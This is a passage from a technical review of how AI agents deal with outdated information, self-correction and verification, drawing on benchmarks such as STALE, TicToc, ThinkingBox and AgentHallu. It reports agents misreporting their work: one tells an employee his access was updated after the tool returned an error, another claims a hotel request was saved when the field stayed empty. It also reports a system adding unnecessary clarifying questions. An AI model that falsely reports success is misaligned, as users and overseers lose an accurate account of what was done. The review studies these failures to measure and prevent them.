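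In August 2026, Sun and He tested this on all of STALE with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts. The overall score rose from 39.5% with retrieval alone to 73.6% with StateAuditor. The rate of acting on the new fact increased from 63.5% to 80.5% for direct conflicts and from 49.0% to 75.5% for propagated ones. A version with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the step that identifies changes, scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from checking drafts rather than from that step. StateAuditor brought no improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

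Newer models still had the problem with retrieval alone. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted 21.5% of false premises in direct conflicts and 12.5% in propagated ones. Some of those failures came from the search, which found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios.

A system that looks for outdated assumptions will also flag some that are still valid. StateAuditor altered 80% of answers that involved no conflict, mostly by adding questions for the user, and judges considered more than half of those questions unnecessary. A version that only repaired clear errors altered 3% of them and still scored 72.3% on STALE.

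### When evidence should only lower confidence

Chao and colleagues illustrate propagated conflicts with a user who has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later reports finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. They take this report to invalidate the belief that the user lives in Portland. Their own definition requires the later statement to imply that the user has left, and it doesn't, because the user could be on holiday in Arizona or staying with family.

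The update rule for belief states shows how much weight the scorpion should have as evidence. The table uses invented values for the starting probabilities and the chances of such a remark.

| Possibility | Before the remark | Chance of such a remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still lives in Portland | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| Has moved to a region with scorpions | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
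| Has moved elsewhere | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

Someone who lives among scorpions is fifty times as likely to make the remark, but few people move to such places, so Portland remains the best guess. If people who don't live among scorpions would make the remark only once in 5,000 cases, the probability of Portland falls from 0.60 to 0.26. A second, independent clue as strong as the first would reduce it from 0.60 to 0.03, but the agent can use that clue only if it kept a note of the first.

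When the probability that the user lives in Portland is 0.60, the right action depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent recommending a restaurant can name the city it has assumed and let the user correct it, but one about to post a passport should ask for the address.

STALE's scoring treats doubt inconsistently. An answer passes the noticing test if it recognises that the old record is "possibly" no longer valid, but it passes the acting test only if it follows the new fact, so a vague answer fails. A model that is reasonably unsure about Portland could therefore pass the first test and fail the second. The reviewers had instructions to reject scenarios with weak evidence, which should limit the problem, but the results don't separate the strong cases from the doubtful ones.

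The broken leg is much stronger evidence than the scorpion, but it overturns only part of the record. The user can't cycle to work this week but probably still likes cycling, which will matter again once the leg heals. If the agent deletes the whole record, it loses that preference too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use four labels to make such distinctions: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. Their system also records which memories depend on which. This idea comes from the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which withdrew a conclusion when its premise failed. If an agent learns that a hotel has sold out, the record that rooms are available is marked as superseded, and a claim based on it is marked as needing verification. A similar record that doesn't depend on the hotel's availability stays active, although choosing records by similarity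 might have retired it too. In their tests, people supplied the links between memories. Without the step that follows those links, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference too small to be statistically clear.

Trusting the later of two records is often sensible, but it can mislead an agent, because a date may show only when someone copied a fact, not when it was last true. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry naming Room B and a stored note naming Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the plain note. When the researchers made the note look as convincing as possible, including giving it a newer date, the model followed it every time. A date one day later than the calendar entry's was enough to produce most of this effect.

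A model that recognises a conflict may still not be suitably cautious either. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting personal records that the available evidence could not reconcile. The models were better at detecting and explaining the conflicts than at adjusting their confidence or asking the user which record was right.

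## Deciding when to look again

A coding agent reads a settings file at nine o'clock, then works on other parts of the project for an hour. At half past nine, a colleague adds a line to the file. At ten, the agent changes one setting and writes the whole file back from the copy in its context, which deletes the colleague's line. Nothing in the context indicated that the file had changed. The agent could only have suspected it by reasoning that an hour had passed and that people sometimes edit settings files.

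### Weighing the risk against the cost of looking

Before an agent acts on an old observation, it should look again if the expected loss from a change it missed is greater than the cost of looking:

p(t) × L > c

Here p(t) is the probability that the fact has changed in the time t since the agent last looked, L is the loss if the agent acts on the outdated version, and c is the cost of another look. If changes happen at random at a steady average rate λ, then

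p(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose people edit the file 0.1 times an hour on average, overwriting an edit costs 50 units, and reading the file costs 1. Looking again pays once p(t) passes 1/50 = 0.02, which happens at

t = −ln(1 − 0.02) / 0.1 = 0.202 hours

or about 12 minutes. The agent doesn't have to reread the file every 12 minutes. It should reread it if it is about to write and its last look was longer ago than that. When c is small compared with L, the limit is roughly c/(λL), so a loss ten times as large shortens it to about 72 seconds, and a file that changes a tenth as often extends it to about two hours.

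The rule assumes that every change does harm, that a second look always reveals it, and that the agent acts immediately after looking. It also assumes a steady rate of change, but people may leave a file alone for a month and then edit it six times in an afternoon. A rate makes no sense for facts that change on a known date. If an appointment is on 6 May, the agent needs only the current date to tell whether it has passed.

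Even when edits come at a steady average rate, the agent seldom knows that rate. It learns little from watching the file for two hours without seeing an edit, because that would happen 82% of the time at 0.1 edits an hour and 14% of the time at one edit an hour. The same problem arises with the copies of pages that web browsers store. The IETF's *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard for such copies, suggests trusting a copy that has no expiry date for perhaps 10% of the time since the page last changed. For a file last edited ten hours ago, that is one hour. If ten hours is also the average gap between edits, the chance of an edit within that hour is 9.5%. That risk may be acceptable for a news page, but for the settings file it means an expected loss of 4.8 units, compared with 1 unit for looking again.

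### Do agents take account of elapsed time?

By default, an agent doesn't know t either. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model receives tokens but not the elapsed time, so a question looks the same whether it arrives after three seconds or three months.

Adding timestamps seems an obvious remedy, and Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. Their dataset, TicToc, contains conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that the old result could answer. The 76 scenarios range from university degree requirements to hotel rooms and stock prices. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and 1,864 passed checks by GPT-4.1 and people. Each comes in three versions that differ only in the gap before the last question. The gaps average three minutes, three days and three months for facts that change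 slowly, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for those that change fastest.

At least five people judged each of the 5,592 resulting samples. They could choose to answer from the old result, call the tool again, or lean toward one of them. Cheng and colleagues scored the choices from 0 (answer) to 3 (call the tool) and discarded every sample with an average score between 0.5 and 2.5. People clearly agreed on the remaining 3,016 samples.

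A model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted a call and how often it answered directly when they didn't. A model that always calls the tool therefore gets 50%, the same as one that guesses. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65%. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", made no difference for most models and added at most four points for a few, so trouble subtracting times was not the main obstacle.

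Without timestamps, some models called tools too rarely and others too often. OpenAI and Qwen models mostly answered from the old result, even when it was probably out of date, while Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called a tool on nearly every sample, including those about facts that hardly ever change. Adding timestamps led most models to make more calls, both where people wanted them and where they didn't. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, so they may have been treating the number of turns as a sign of how old the result was. Reasoning barely helped the Qwen3 models, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

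These scores measure agreement with people's expectations, not whether the fact had changed. The annotators also saw all three versions of a conversation together, which drew their attention to the gap more than the models' prompts did. Even so, the models disagreed with people on many cases that the annotators found clear.

Briefly reminding models that the environment may change and that they should be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Preference training worked much better. Small open models trained on 50 of the scenarios improved greatly on the other 26. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest one given preference training had 8 billion parameters.

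### Knowing the date and ignoring it

TicToc requires a judgement about how fast things change. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using events with fixed dates. In one case, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the conversation records that the user should fast beforehand and bring certain documents. On 5 June the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. A good answer leaves out the fasting, but it doesn't assume that the check-up took place, because the user may have missed or postponed it.

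The agents had a clock tool, and four of the five models usually called it only when they needed the date. They called it in 157 of 168 cases when the request left out the date, and in 30 of 168 when the request included it. The table shows what happened when the user returned 30 or 120 days after the event. The last column also covers tests in which the program supplied the date or a clock reading.

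| Model | Called the clock | Called it, but treated the event as upcoming | Reasoned that the date had passed, but treated the event as upcoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 | 58 of 87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 | 53 of 88 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 | 5 of 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 84 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 of 28 | – | – |

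In 116 of 346 answers, a model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but still advised the user as if the event was still to come. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since these four models each answered at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly. But nearly all the contradictions came from two models, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none, so not all current models have this fault.

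Su and colleagues then gave the models more explicit information about time. When the request included the date, the number of responses that treated a past event as upcoming fell from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. It fell from 73 to 32 in 124 pairs with an inserted clock reading, and from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs with a note stating that the event's date had passed. With that note, the model doesn't have to work out whether the event is over, whereas an agent told "three days passed" in TicToc must still judge how quickly hotel rooms sell out.

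Models still guessed what had happened despite the note. Of 189 answers that followed it, 102 contained words associated with a completed event, although this count includes cautious phrasings such as "if you have already had the check-up".

A longer absence made the mistake more common in one condition. With an inserted clock reading, answers that treated the event as upcoming rose from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120. One explanation Su and colleagues offer is that models read "tonight" in the old notes as the evening of the new question. Every conversation in the test included an earlier plan to rest "tonight" and resume preparations the next day, and the new question was also about "tonight". The rates could therefore be lower in conversations that don't repeat the word. The conversations were also synthetic and all in Chinese.

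A model can receive elapsed time without reading it as text. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) feeds the number of seconds directly into the internal activity of a small Qwen model, so that misleading text in the prompt cannot alter it. After training, the model chose the right action, such as reusing or refreshing a stored result, in 93% of cases. Accuracy fell to 55% when the time was missing and to 33% when the program supplied the time from another case, which the model usually followed. A version trained with ordinary timestamps in the prompt did better, at 99%. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend plain code for simple expiry checks, since a fixed rule gets them all right.

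### Leaving the check to the software

Programmers have long dealt with outdated copies of data, and their remedies don't depend on a language model keeping track of time. Each remedy addresses a different part of the problem.

| Measure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp on each observation | The agent doesn't know how old its information is | The agent ignores the age or misjudges how fast the fact changes |
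| Expiry date | The agent uses a copy beyond its set lifetime | The fact changes before the copy expires |
| Rereading just before acting | The agent misses a change that happened during its earlier steps | Someone makes a change between the reading and the action |
| Version check on writing | The agent overwrites a version it hasn't seen | Something else that the action depends on has changed |
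| Automatic notice of changes | The agent misses a change in something it monitors | The change affects something that nobody monitors, or the monitor fails |

An expiry date lets the source of the information, rather than its reader, decide how long a copy is good for. Under the IETF standard, a web server can send a page with a maximum age of 600 seconds. The program that stores the page adds the time since the page arrived to any age it already had, and treats it as stale once the total exceeds 600 seconds. The server can also forbid the program to reuse a stale copy without checking it. To check, the program sends the copy's version tag or modification date, and if nothing has changed, the server replies "304 Not Modified" without sending the page again. Not resending the page lowers c in the decision rule, so checking more often becomes worthwhile. An agent's tools could similarly attach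 lifetimes to their results, with a short one for seat availability on a flight and a long one for the airline's baggage rules.

Rereading matters most before an action that the agent can't undo, such as deleting a database, because L is then so large that even a recent observation may not be recent enough. An edit can still occur between reading and writing. If that gap is five seconds, the chance of an edit is about 1 in 7,000 at 0.1 edits an hour, but 57% when a team of agents updates the same file ten times a minute.

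A version check closes this gap for writes, and nobody has to estimate how often the file changes. MDN's *HTTP conditional requests*, a guide for web developers, calls the accident with the settings file a "lost update" and explains the usual defence, optimistic locking. When the agent reads the file, the server also sends a tag that identifies the current version. The agent returns this tag with its write and asks the server to accept the write only if the tag still matches. If the colleague has saved a new version since then, the server rejects the write with the error "412 Precondition Failed", and the agent has to read the file again and merge the two sets of changes.

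The check works only if the server supports it. Strauss noted in a discussion of the HTTP standard that a server that issues no tag for a file may ignore the condition and accept the write. A tag also belongs to one web address, so it may not protect a record that people can edit through both a form and a data interface. A draft submitted to the IETF proposes a check that would cover all views of one record. Many actions have no version to compare. An agent can confirm that an order form is unchanged and still order at a price that has gone up. It can also send an email whose contents are no longer true.

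Coding agents use a looser check for small edits. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes Claude Code's Edit tool, which replaces an exact piece of text with another. Even if the file has changed since the model last read it, the edit goes through as long as the old text matches the current file exactly and unambiguously, and the tool reports that the file contains other changes. This check would have preserved the colleague's line. It could still miss a conflict, for example if the edited line refers to a setting that the colleague renamed elsewhere in the file. The report of other changes gives the model a reason to reread the file before making further edits that depend on the surrounding text.

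Replacing a whole file carries more risk. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must read an existing file in the current conversation before they can overwrite it, while newer models can in many cases overwrite a file they have never read. Even the stricter requirement would not by itself have protected the colleague's line, because the agent had already read the file at nine o'clock.

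Claude Code also has a Monitor tool, which runs a command in the background and passes each line of its output to the model. If the command had watched the settings file, the agent would have received the colleague's edit as a new observation. But the agent has to set up the monitoring first, and agents sometimes fail to do this kind of setup. In some runs in the simulated homes that Dai and colleagues used, the agent program Hermes never created the future actions that the task required.

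## Self-correction and checks that bring in new evidence

An agent that rereads a settings file before changing it gets new evidence. Developers often use a simpler safeguard called self-correction, in which the model reviews and revises its output using only what it has already read and written. For example, a coding agent might reread its patch and change a line. If it instead runs the tests and changes the line because one failed, it is responding to outside evidence, since the test would have failed whatever the agent believed. A second model that reads the patch adds no new facts about the project, but it may not make the same mistakes as the first.

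### The early studies

In *Self-Refine* (March 2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, such as making dialogue more engaging or fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence. In mathematics they rose by 0.2 points at most. ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematical solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

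*Reflexion* (2023) relied on outside feedback. After each attempt, the agent received a success or failure signal from the environment and wrote itself a lesson for the next attempt. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. The GPT-4 sample had only 200 questions, but the other models also did worse. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

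Huang and colleagues also found that some of the reported gains from self-correction came from poor initial prompts. On the task of fitting concepts into a sentence, the model scored 81.8% with a clearer initial prompt, and adding self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Reasoning models that recheck their answers

Newer reasoning models often recheck their answers without being asked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this in *First Try Matters*, testing eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of mathematics problems. They located each point where a model reached a possible answer and counted the text after the first such answer as reflection. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged.

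Many of the first answers were right, so that figure alone doesn't show that rechecking fails. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) has a more telling result. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 repaired only five wrong answers by checking them afterwards, and that all five repairs were changes of format.

Self-correction works better when the model can easily verify an answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on tasks that included finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on this task, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed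 9.3% from right to wrong.

Results are also mixed across open-weight models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 of them to revise their answers to questions about reading comprehension, arithmetic and causation. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

These tests use questions that a model can answer from its prompt and its own knowledge. But nothing in the prompt can confirm an agent's belief about a file it has never opened.

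### Why a review may accept the error

One reason to expect self-correction to be limited is that the reviewer reads the same context that led to the mistake, including the false belief, so it tends to accept that belief. Suppose the agent that guessed that a shop uses PostgreSQL reviews its database script. The script may be flawless for PostgreSQL. A careful reviewer could notice that no observation supports the guess, but it can't learn that the shop uses MySQL by rereading the context, whereas it could by opening the settings file.

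Developers can change the context by starting a new session for the review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. It scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sharing a session therefore explained little of what the reviewer missed. But a second review in the original session scored only 21.7%, significantly below the fresh session. Planted errors may be easier to notice than errors that come from the model's own reasoning.

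There is better evidence that models go easy on their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%. These models often had the information needed to correct the error but didn't correct it.

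Most of the errors in that experiment were not made by the tested model. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the other errors wherever they appeared.

A second model used as a checker is only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A checker can also become less effective without sharing any weakness with the model it checks. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a fixed checker missed a larger share of errors as the checked model became more capable, because the remaining errors were subtler. These results came from single training runs, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.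 A checker that accepts many wrong answers may also be lenient rather than share a model's blind spots. *Verification Mirage* (2026) points out that to tell the difference, researchers have to compare how often the checker accepts its own errors with how often it accepts other models' errors.

### Can training teach a model to recheck?

One reply to the argument is that models overlook their errors only because their training data rarely contains corrections. Tsui's results partly support this. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training.

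Kang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They trained two small models on solutions that either stopped at the first right answer or kept rechecking until they had reached it up to six times. Training on the solutions with the most rechecking raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than training on those with the least, but 3.75 of these points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

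*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors are harder to correct.

Training can make a model more likely to look for errors in its own text, but it can't supply a fact about a particular shop's database. An agent would benefit more from learning to open the settings file than from learning to reread the script.

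### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that 10% of an agent's steps are wrong and that the agent fixes every error a check catches. A check that catches 80% of the errors leaves 2% of steps wrong, while one that misses the same kinds of errors as the agent and catches only 20% leaves 8%. A second, independent check that also catches 80% would reduce the 2% to 0.4%, but repeating the weak check may find almost nothing new.

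Checks also flag some correct steps. The table assumes that each check flags 5% of correct steps. The last row also assumes that the agent then replaces all of these flagged steps with wrong ones.

| Out of 1,000 steps | Check catches 80% of errors | Check catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 80 |
| Correct steps flagged | 45 | 45 |
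| Wrong in total if the agent spoils every flagged correct step | 65 | 125 |

With the weaker check, the agent ends up with more errors than it started with. Zhang gives the general rule for revised answers. If A is the original accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

When a model is 90% accurate, a revision procedure that repairs 20% of its errors lowers accuracy if it spoils more than 2.2% of right answers. At 99% accuracy, even a procedure that repairs 80% of errors lowers accuracy if it spoils more than 0.8% of right answers. Weaker models have fewer right answers to spoil. Revision spoiled 19% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers in arithmetic, yet the model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started at only 17.4%.

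The rule gives equal weight to spoiling a correct answer and repairing a wrong one, but the two are seldom equally important when an agent is taking actions. A false alarm might only make the agent reread a file, which takes a moment, but it could also make the agent repeat a payment, which costs the user money.

### Checking before and after an action

Most actions have preconditions, which must hold for the action to work, and effects, which should hold afterwards. Before a refund, a program can confirm that the order exists, that the rules allow a refund and that the customer hasn't already received one. Afterwards, it can read the order again to see whether the refund appears. The version check that protects a file from being overwritten also tests a precondition. These checks use evidence from the environment, so they don't depend on what the agent believes.

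Both kinds of check have worked in experiments. Granite succeeded in every run once Roig told it to look up the database structure before querying, and design agents falsely reported success far less often when they had to measure the design first.

A check is useful only if its result determines what happens next. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an employee named Daniel asks for write access to an internal application. The agent looks up his account and sees that he has read-only access. It then tries to grant write access, and the tool returns an error because he already has access to the application, but the agent tells Daniel that it has updated his access.

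The agent should have revoked the read-only access, granted the new access, verified the change and recorded it in a support ticket. The information it received was enough to show that its action had failed. If the program had looked up Daniel's account again before allowing a success message, it would have found the old access level and could have stopped the message.

### Inspecting the final state

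ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment, judges agents by the records they leave behind. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room away from the lifts. The agent asks for the booking reference, checks the reservation and says it has added the request. But the field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds this out only at check-in.

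Each ThinkingBox task starts from a known set of records, which the agent can change only through the tools it receives. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the expected one. It accepts any route to the right result, but rejects wrong, missing or extra changes. For 30 of the 507 tasks, a language model also checks the final message, for instance to confirm that the agent told the guest a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

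The tasks come from five fictional businesses, including a hotel group and a car insurer. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
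| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts over 20 runs of each task, but it passed 241 tasks every time and failed 106 every time. Its success therefore depended mostly on the task, because an agent with a 66.5% chance on every task would almost never pass one 20 times in a row. Retrying those 106 tasks would seldom produce a pass. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average, but its results varied between runs on 334 tasks. Retrying could help on these, provided that something other than the agent's own report shows which attempt succeeded.

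The agents' reports were a poor guide to whether they had completed the task. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then closed the conversation as though the task was complete. In 67% of all the failed runs, the agent did this and the last tool response contained no explicit error. Blocking reports of success whenever the last tool response contained an explicit error would therefore have stopped only about one in six of the failures that looked complete. In the database comparison, 78% of all failed runs had a wrong value and 43% had an unintended additional change.

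Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures, averaged across models, to tool errors, unmet preconditions or failed lookups that the agent didn't recover from. This may be an overestimate, because they put any run with such a problem in this category, even if the agent also made other mistakes.

Comparing the final database with the expected one works only because the task writers already knew the right result. In ordinary work, a program can check narrower facts, such as whether the field for special requests contains the guest's preference. Final-state checks can also miss false reports. On 477 of the tasks, an agent that does the work correctly but describes it wrongly still passes.

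### Finding the first faulty step

A failed final check shows that something went wrong but not where. To repair the run without starting over, the agent has to find the step that caused the failure. Liu and colleagues tested this in *AgentHallu* with 13 models and 693 recorded runs. The models had to name the step responsible in the 443 runs that contained a hallucination.

Of the models that read whole runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it identified the right step in only 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. Long runs were harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for those of eleven or more.

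Errors in using tools were the hardest to locate, and the five proprietary models found only 11.6% of them on average. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to work out the state of the environment from the record. The overall scores probably underestimate how well these models would do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues removed the cases on which four language models fully agreed.

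Checks during the run make it easier to find where an error began. If a program checks the effect of every action, the search can start at the first failed check. Going back to that point may also require undoing later changes in the environment.

### Uncertainty and questions

An agent can also focus its checks on the steps it is least sure about, but it has to account for uncertainty from earlier steps. Suppose it is 70% sure that the shop uses PostgreSQL, and 99% sure that its script will work if the shop does. Its confidence that the plan will work should be 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%. An estimate based only on the script would be 99%. The probability that a whole chain of steps is right is the product of the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Kaddour and colleagues that says agents tend to overestimate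 this probability.

Zhang tested whether such signals can show when a revision is worthwhile, though on single answers, not an agent's steps. A small program used features of the first answer, including the model's confidence, to decide whether to request a revision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two of the tests.

| Model and task | Keep the first answer | Always revise | Revise selectively |
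|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading questions | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal questions | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

Selective revision helped the first model considerably, but it eliminated the whole benefit of revision for the second. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that all the selection rules were chosen without using the test answers.

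An agent that is still uncertain can gather more evidence, ask the user or decline to act. Gathering evidence or asking makes sense only when the expected loss from a mistake outweighs the time and effort involved, and the result would resolve the uncertainty.

Some facts are available only from the user. In one ThinkingBox task, a customer wants an update on a support ticket but doesn't know which email address the account uses. The agent asks for a name, a ticket number or an order number, and the customer provides an order number. Asking gave the agent enough information to find the account, but the run still failed because the agent never made the required change to the records.

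Agents are not yet good at deciding when to hold back, as their low scores on AgentAbstain show. They can also ask unnecessary questions, as StateAuditor often did.

The simulated users in ThinkingBox always cooperate and keep to one goal, but real users may misremember. So if a shop owner tells an agent which database the shop uses, the agent should still check the shop's database settings if it can read them.

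## Writing down what is known and what is uncertain

A fact that an agent has checked or heard from a user is useful only if the agent still takes it into account many steps later. By then, the fact is one line among hundreds in the context, mixed with guesses, failed commands and abandoned plans. One remedy is to keep an explicit record of the current situation. The agent, or a program running beside it, updates this record after each observation, and the agent consults the record when choosing actions instead of relying on the raw history alone.

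The table compares what four kinds of task record keep from the search for the mug, just after the agent has found the cabinet empty.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Every command and reply so far | Nothing, but the agent has to work out the present situation again at each step |
| Summary | "I have searched the cabinet and still need the mug" | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
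| Single best estimate | "The mug is on the countertop" | The other places where the mug could be |
| Belief state | Countertop 50%; shelf, sink and microwave 17% each | The observations behind the numbers |

A correctly computed belief state makes the history redundant. A language model that writes its beliefs in words only approximates this calculation, so the text can contain mistakes. If the agent has discarded the history, it can't look up the observations that contradict them.

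### Reflecting on the state and the goal

The simplest design changes only what the model writes before each action. A ReAct agent reasons freely, usually about what to do next. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) instead told the agent to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". After finding a spray bottle, a ReAct agent might write that it will pick the bottle up. A ReflAct agent writes that it is at the second cabinet, has found the bottle, and is closer to its goal of putting the bottle on the toilet.

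The wording matters because the agent's choice of action depends heavily on its latest thought. In 134 ALFWorld games, Kim and colleagues found that the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities over possible actions averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct's thoughts. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one action. An unfounded thought can therefore make a wrong action much more likely, just as a sound thought does for the right action. In one game, an agent looking for a soap bar took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then decided to search the same cabinet for the soap bar.

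The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments.

| Model | ALFWorld, no thoughts | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, ReflAct | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 | 27.5 | 33.2 |
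| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 | 53.1 | 58.8 |

These models date from 2024. ReflAct improved the results of all four in ALFWorld, by 2 to 31 percentage points, and helped less in ScienceWorld. One ReflAct agent tried to cool a lettuce with the fridge while standing at a countertop, and the game returned "Nothing happens". The agent wrote that it had to be at the fridge, went there and succeeded.

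Writing down the state and goal did not by itself produce ReflAct's gain over ReAct. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 28.4% of games when it wrote down only its state, 20.9% when it wrote down only its goal, and 29.9% when it wrote down both. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from relating the state to the goal. But ReflAct's prompt also contained a worked example in which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the thoughts as reflections, so the comparison with ReAct doesn't show how much of the gain came from the instruction and how much from the example.

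A reflection usually gives only a single best estimate. But a ReflAct agent still has its full history, so an earlier observation can contradict a mistaken reflection.

### A written belief in place of the history

Keeping the full history takes a lot of compute in long tasks. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) removes the history and lets the agent carry forward only a written belief. At each step, the agent calls the same language model twice.

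1. The model reads the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the resulting observation, and writes a new belief.
2. The model reads the instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action.

In symbols, with b for the belief, a for the action, o for the observation and π for the model:

b_t ~ π(· | instructions, b_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

a_t ~ π(· | instructions, b_t)

The first line has the same form as a belief-state update, except that the model writes the update in words and no rule guarantees the result.

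In Wordle, the player guesses a secret five-letter word. One agent's belief excluded C, O, N and Y and placed R somewhere other than second. It guessed STARE and learned that A and R were in the right positions and that S, T and E were not in the word. Its new belief listed seven excluded letters and placed A third and R fourth. The next call did not include the guesses themselves.

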